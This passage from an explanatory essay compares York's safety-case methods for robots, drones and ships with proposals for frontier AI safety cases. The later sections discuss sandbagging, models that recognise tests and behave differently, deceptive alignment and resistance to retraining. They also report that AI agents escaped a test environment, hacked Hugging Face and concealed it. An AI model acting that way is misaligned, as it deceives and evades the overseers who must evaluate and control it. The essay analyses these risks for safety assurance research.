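The abstract presents "local safety", a guarantee about each single action, as a result of the method when perception is imperfect, but the body of the paper leaves that guarantee to future work. The guarantee is hard to establish because conformal prediction needs labelled images that resemble those the robot meets in use. The team collected images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, whereas a shielded robot will visit some positions more often than others. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running and repeating the process, but have not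 investigated whether this works. The probability $1-\alpha$ also applies to only one image at a time. If errors were independent, a prediction set that contains the truth 99.5% of the time would miss it at least once on about 14% of 30-step journeys.

The experiment used a small wheeled robot, simulated in Gazebo, in place of the aircraft. The team divided the robot's safe positions and headings into 15 states and gave it three actions. They took 5,500 images and used 15% of them to set the cut-off and another 15% to measure the network's errors. They then put the error rates into a mathematical model and computed what would happen over up to 30 steps.

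Compared with a shield that relies on the network's single best guess, the conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. With sets that contain the truth 95% of the time, the robot also completed more journeys. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, so the robot often got stuck and completed fewer journeys than with the ordinary shield. Some of the safety improvement at these settings comes from robots that stopped before they could fail.

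Whether getting stuck is acceptable depends on the machine. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and call for help, and perhaps a glovebox arm can too, but a large ship cannot stop quickly. The mathematical model is also optimistic in drawing a new perception error at every step, based only on the robot's true state, because glare on a real camera can mislead the network for many frames in a row.

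### A drone in a simulated mine

Testers also have to decide which situations to try. In 2024, Imrie and a larger group published ALOFT, a simulated mine for testing a drone. They built the mine from laser scans of a mock-up in a research lab. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025), which Imrie did not co-author, uses the simulation to develop a way of measuring how many kinds of situation a set of tests has covered.

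Their grid has five yes-or-no features: whether the drone must turn a corner, whether something blocks its path, whether it flies near a wall, whether the lights are on, and whether a person is present. This gives 32 situations. The program picks situations at random, flies the drone through them and records any collision or failure to slow down near a person.

To check that the method finds faults, Proma and colleagues planted three, and it detected all of them. When they delayed the detection of people by three seconds, the drone did not slow down in time. When they made the drone register a false collision every 20 seconds, it hit a wall. The third fault changed how close the drone had to get to each waypoint, and it crashed before reaching the next one. In a test in total darkness with no planted fault, the drone flew part of its route, helped by its depth camera, and then hit a bar.

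A safety case can cite a coverage score of this kind as a definite result, but covering all 32 situations would provide little evidence about a working mine. The team's fuller description of a mine includes dust, moisture, airflow and methane, and has thousands of combinations. The grid also omits dim light and includes only full light and total darkness.

### Ships and the behaviour of others

In his 2026 interview with the University of York, Imrie argued that the crews of other ships might change their behaviour when they meet an autonomous ship, unlike the walls of a mine when a drone arrives. Seafarers everywhere follow COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions, which set out what to do when ships overtake, cross or meet head-on. Imrie says that engineers can encode these rules for an autonomous ship, but would struggle to encode the duty to avoid a collision when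 the other vessel does not appear to be following them.

When two motor vessels cross, for example, the one that sees the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other must hold its course and speed. If the first ship does not turn, the second has to decide whether the first ship's crew are late, distracted or about to act. If it moves too early, it may turn into the path of a ship that was going to give way, and if it waits too long, they collide. The regulations provide for this departure from the rule, but leave the timing to the judgement of a competent sailor. Engineers therefore have no precise requirement to test against, and would have to simulate the many ways a crew can behave badly. Imrie rejects rewriting COLREGs to suit AI, because it would "drastically hinder seafarers".

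His other concern is that there is hardly any data on how autonomous ships affect real traffic. A crew that distrusts an autonomous ship may give it more room or manoeuvre earlier than usual. The ship and the crew then respond to each other, and traffic as a whole could change in ways that the assurance process never covered. Imrie offers no measurements showing that this happens, but there is good reason to expect a problem, because tests before deployment use the behaviour of crews who have rarely or never met such a ship.

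For nuclear sites, ONR suggests a partial solution, which is to start with strict controls, collect data in early operation, and relax the controls as the evidence allows. This would also help at sea, but less, because crews of other ships may treat the first autonomous ship in a strait very differently from the hundredth. The early data could therefore go out of date as the fleet grows.

Ships that each follow local rules are somewhat like a swarm of ants, which find food by following one another's pheromone trails without any ant directing the search. Imrie's idea of monitoring deployed systems for emergent behaviour might therefore suit shipping too, but he describes it as a current interest and has not set out a worked method. A monitor's designers would have to decide what counts as a high reading. Even then, a high reading would not show whether the new behaviour is dangerous, because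 ships that settle into orderly lanes might score as highly as ships that have started to crowd one another.

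## How do these safety cases differ from those proposed for frontier AI models?

Since 2024, researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that these proposals use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. All three work at York, and Habli belongs to the same centre as Imrie. Imrie himself does not appear to have taken a public position on frontier models.

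### The 2024 proposals

Most of this work builds on two papers. In one of them, *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that developers start by describing what they want to deploy and where. The developers would then turn the vague claim "this won't cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's server. They would justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that companies with permission to adapt the model will obey the terms of service. Finally, they would divide the system into smaller parts and assess the risk from each part alone, then from the parts together. The system can be very large, because it includes every running copy of the model, the surrounding software and the people who review suspicious outputs.

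Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The developers allow a margin for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once improvements have used up that margin, the case expires and the developers must write a new one.

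No test could show directly that this objective is met. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, whereas 500 trials were enough for the delivery vehicle's collision limit. Frontier developers therefore have to argue indirectly, from what the model can do or is inclined to do.

Safety cases for frontier AI models also have no agreed level of acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over a deployment as an example. If the deployment lasts a year, this is 10,000 times looser than the limit in the other sketch, for a catastrophe of roughly the same size. Both numbers are only illustrations, but a regulator would have to choose one.

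### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on an inability argument, that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Clymer and colleagues compare this to trusting that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. They also describe arguments that restrictions prevent the model from causing harm, that it behaves well although it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

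To build an inability argument, a red team (experts who act as attackers) lists ways a user or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if the model were unrestricted. Testing directly whether a model can help build a biological weapon would be dangerous, so the team designs a safer proxy task, such as answering questions about the subject. The team reasons that any model capable of the attack would also pass the proxy task, so a model that fails the task is not capable of the attack.

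This only works if the attack requires the proxy task. One threat on the list is a model that earns money and copies itself across the internet, and the example proxy is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. A model that earns money another way could fail that task and still spread.

Developers also have to show that a model that fails the task cannot do it. Careful prompting can greatly improve a model's performance, and an advanced model might deliberately hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model further on human demonstrations of the task and testing it again. But the model may be able to use a method that the demonstrations do not show, the extra training may not work well, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand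 well when this check is reliable.

Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as practical and potentially strong, but expect it to stop working as models improve, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. This has already happened for cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that evaluations strongly suggested models could not escape to an unmonitored server. In the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it, as Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a briefing for Britain's House of Commons Library. The developer of such a model could hardly argue that it is incapable of a cyberattack, and would have to base its safety case on safeguards or the model's behaviour instead.

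### What developers have published

Leading developers have safety frameworks, company-wide policies that typically list dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do if a model acquires them. A safety case applies to one system. Buhl and colleagues say that a developer could start from its framework when writing a safety case, but would also have to justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model just below a capability threshold is safe enough to release.

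Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both include safety cases, but the work published so far is mostly preparatory. Feakins and colleagues list 13 relevant documents, including research papers, templates, sketches and the two companies' frameworks. None is a complete safety case for a released model, and the researchers report that none of the listed research has been formally peer reviewed.

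Anthropic has since published a 104-page risk report, organised by type of catastrophe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's policy, criticises the omission of some risks and proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section to explain each one. A GSN argument needs a similar explanation to support its assumption that the hazard list is complete.

British law has required offshore operators to submit safety cases since the 1990s, but it has no equivalent requirement for companies that build frontier AI models. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Rough reports that by October 2026 the government had not introduced that legislation. It had gained a power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it.

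Even a willing developer would have trouble writing a complete case. The UK's AI Security Institute says that every current approach to measuring and reducing the risks from very capable systems depends on open scientific or engineering questions. *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) sets out open questions about method and implementation, including what the top-level claim should be, which notation to use, and how far current training encourages models to deceive.

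### The criticism from York

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that frontier safety cases justify a decision to deploy a model that already exists. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, and none of their six proposed steps concerns how developers trained the model. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which they say are safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout their development, rather than because test aircraft did not crash.

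A medical example shows what they want. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can seriously harm a patient. The original policy recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, while clinicians had made one in 3%. The team added a penalty for large changes, gave the system information about relative dose changes, and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%. The safety case can then record the hazard, the change in design and the improvement. (The figures show that the policy became more like the clinicians', not that patients would do better.)

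The escape from OpenAI's test environment supports the York position because it happened during an internal evaluation, when a safety case written only for public release would have come too late. Clymer and colleagues partly anticipated this by defining deployment to include internal use and testing in less secure surroundings. They also want auditors to keep monitoring a model after release. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind considers safety cases during development as well as before and after deployment, according to Habli and colleagues.

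York's own practice also differs less from the safety cases proposed for frontier models than the engine comparison suggests. Nearly all the evidence for the delivery vehicle comes from trials of the finished policy, although the team set its requirements before training.

Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommend safety cases partly because nuclear power, aviation and other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues also argue that if frontier developers drop the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' experience is no longer a reason to expect the frontier version to work. This seems right, although the frontier version might still work for other reasons.

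Another complaint is that arguments are missing. A template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks goes straight from evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack. York's own example also connects goals directly to evidence, which GSN allows. The difference is the strength of the claim. A test result can directly support "filtering the data reduced harmful answers", but "no risk" needs an explanation of why the tests cover every kind of novel attack.

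Feakins and colleagues also find that the literature defines hazards inconsistently. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as something like billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, while others focus on a capability, such as helping to make weapons, or on models that scheme against their developers. Standard safety engineering separates a hazard (a potential source of harm) from a hazardous event (an event that can cause harm) and from the risk, which combines probability and severity. Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving a model a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who would decide.

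### York's example of a frontier argument

Feakins and colleagues use GSN to show how a better argument might look. The argument's top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. It covers deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and output that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each of these hazardous events, the argument has separate goals for development, deployment and the period after deployment.

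On weapons, developers would filter dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests. They would limit some kinds of access to users with verified identities and monitor outputs after release. On deceptive alignment, they would use training methods that make the model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reaches its answers. They would also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it can detect when it is being evaluated, and monitor its reasoning during use.

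A reviewer can see from the diagram at which stage a control is missing, which is an advantage over a report on a finished model. However, the diagram is a template with placeholders for evidence, such as an "X%" fall in harmful outputs compared with earlier models. Filling in the number would not complete the argument, because even a 90% reduction could leave too much risk, and the template sets no limit like the one on the delivery vehicle's collisions. Feakins and colleagues say that setting such requirements is among the hardest problems for advanced AI.

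Their complaint about definitions also partly applies to the example. By the definitions they quote, deceptive alignment looks more like a hazard than an event, but they call it both. The diagram gives two published definitions of deceptive alignment for the developer to choose between.

### Why AMLAS does not transfer directly

Engineers using AMLAS derive requirements from a known system, such as a car with a known braking distance. A general-purpose model may write a poem for one user and control another user's software, so engineers have no single system from which to derive its requirements.

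Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of a large model discover many of its capabilities only after training it, and its behaviour changes with prompts and with the tools it can use. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but a supplier may update a language model after another company has built a product on it. Evaluators also often lack a correct answer to compare with, so they may have to argue that the model is no worse than an existing human or automated system that nobody certified.

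Frontier researchers can reasonably assume the worst operating domain instead of specifying one. An inability argument is supposed to hold even if the developer publishes the model and removes every restriction, so the developer does not need to predict who will use it or how. This no longer helps once the model is capable of serious harm, because the argument then depends on safeguards and access rules, and the developer has to describe the setting in which the model will be used.

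Testing also differs, because a frontier model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Keeping the verification data from the developers does not prevent this. The delivery vehicle's policy receives only distances from its sensors and has no concept of an evaluation, whereas a frontier model may have been trained on text about the evaluations that researchers use. Finding more test cases would not solve the problem, because the model might behave well in all of them. York's template addresses it by checking whether the model can tell that it is being evaluated, but a safety case would also need evidence that those checks work.

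### Does writing a safety case bias the writer?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the burden of proof should lie with developers but doubts that safety cases would enforce it. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025), he argues that asking researchers to show why a model is safe will make them worse at noticing why it is not. Commercial pressure would make this worse, because a company would very likely proceed even if its researchers could not write a good case. He expects companies to produce bad safety cases and does not expect criticism of those cases to stop them.

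Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports, which collect the strongest evidence for and against danger. A report would cover security incidents, cases of misbehaviour, broken commitments and the views of employees. Independent experts would review the report, which could include a safety case for them to criticise. Anthropic's 104-page document is also called a risk report, but whether it meets his standard depends on what evidence it contains and who can check it.

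He also considers the objection to his own proposal that companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it, so the public may hear that there is "no compelling evidence" of risk and conclude that it is fine to proceed. If companies had to make a positive case for safety, the same lack of evidence would count against them. This is probably the best reason to keep safety cases, but it requires someone with the power to stop companies from proceeding.

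Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already does much of what Greenblatt wants, because its purpose is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. They say his criticism repeats an old debate in their field about "paper safety", the practice of treating a safety case as a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already assumed.

The history of that debate supports Greenblatt's position at least as much as the York reply's. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, recalled in a speech that the aircraft's safety case had missed obvious risks and had produced "a large amount of paper" saying that it was safe. The faults he listed included prior assumptions of safety and a lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft. This happened in an industry with an established safety-case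 tradition. The York reply describes what a good safety case should do, whereas Greenblatt is predicting what companies under pressure will write.

The Nimrod review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues adapt the idea by having independent experts write a risk case against the developer's safety case, as if the model were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. This is a weak objection to using both, because an opposing expert would look for the evidence that the developer's own researchers had reason to overlook.

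*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes Clymer, who expects most of the benefit of writing safety cases to come from making researchers' reasoning clearer. He says that working on them drew his attention to failures too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. He and Greenblatt are both relying on judgement, and both effects could be real, because a researcher can understand an argument better and still be too keen for it to succeed.

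### How York tries to cover both kinds of system

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument by Habli and colleagues connects York's methods to the frontier proposals. Its top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from a system, who bears its risks and whether that is fair. This rests on an argument about the whole system, including its hazards, human operators and any backup equipment, which rests on arguments about the AI models inside the system. AMLAS supplies the argument for a model built for one purpose. For a general-purpose model, Habli and colleagues redraw the proposal by Clymer and colleagues in GSN, and require developers to define terms such as "unacceptable outcomes".

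Suppose a hospital adapts a general-purpose language model to recommend treatments. The developer would argue that the underlying model has no uncontrolled dangerous capabilities. The hospital's engineers would use AMLAS to argue that the adapted version meets its clinical requirements, and the system argument would cover what happens when a doctor trusts a wrong recommendation. Neither an argument that the model cannot help make biological weapons nor a study of the ward would cover both kinds of hazard.

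Habli and colleagues concede that some capabilities are worrying in any setting, such as hiding behaviour during testing or undermining human oversight. They want developers to ensure with high confidence that models do not behave in these ways, then assess safety once they know where the model will operate. This is a sensible division of work, but the general-purpose section of the argument still needs evidence that a model is incapable, controlled or trustworthy. Providing that evidence is the hardest part, and GSN cannot supply it. Habli and colleagues call for case studies on real systems.

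The table compares the delivery vehicle with a frontier case of the kind that Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues propose.

| | Delivery vehicle | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | One vehicle and its driving policy | The model, its safeguards and means of access, sometimes with all running copies and staff |
| Operating domain | A simulated area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones | Open-ended use by many people |
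| Hazards | Collisions and damage to goods | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control, with disputed definitions |
| Evidence | Driving trials and model checking | Proxy tasks, red-team reports, expert judgement and forecasts |
| Timing | From before training through to deployment | Mainly before a deployment decision, with later monitoring and renewal |
| Reviewer | A separate verification team | An internal or external reviewer, then the company's board or a regulator |
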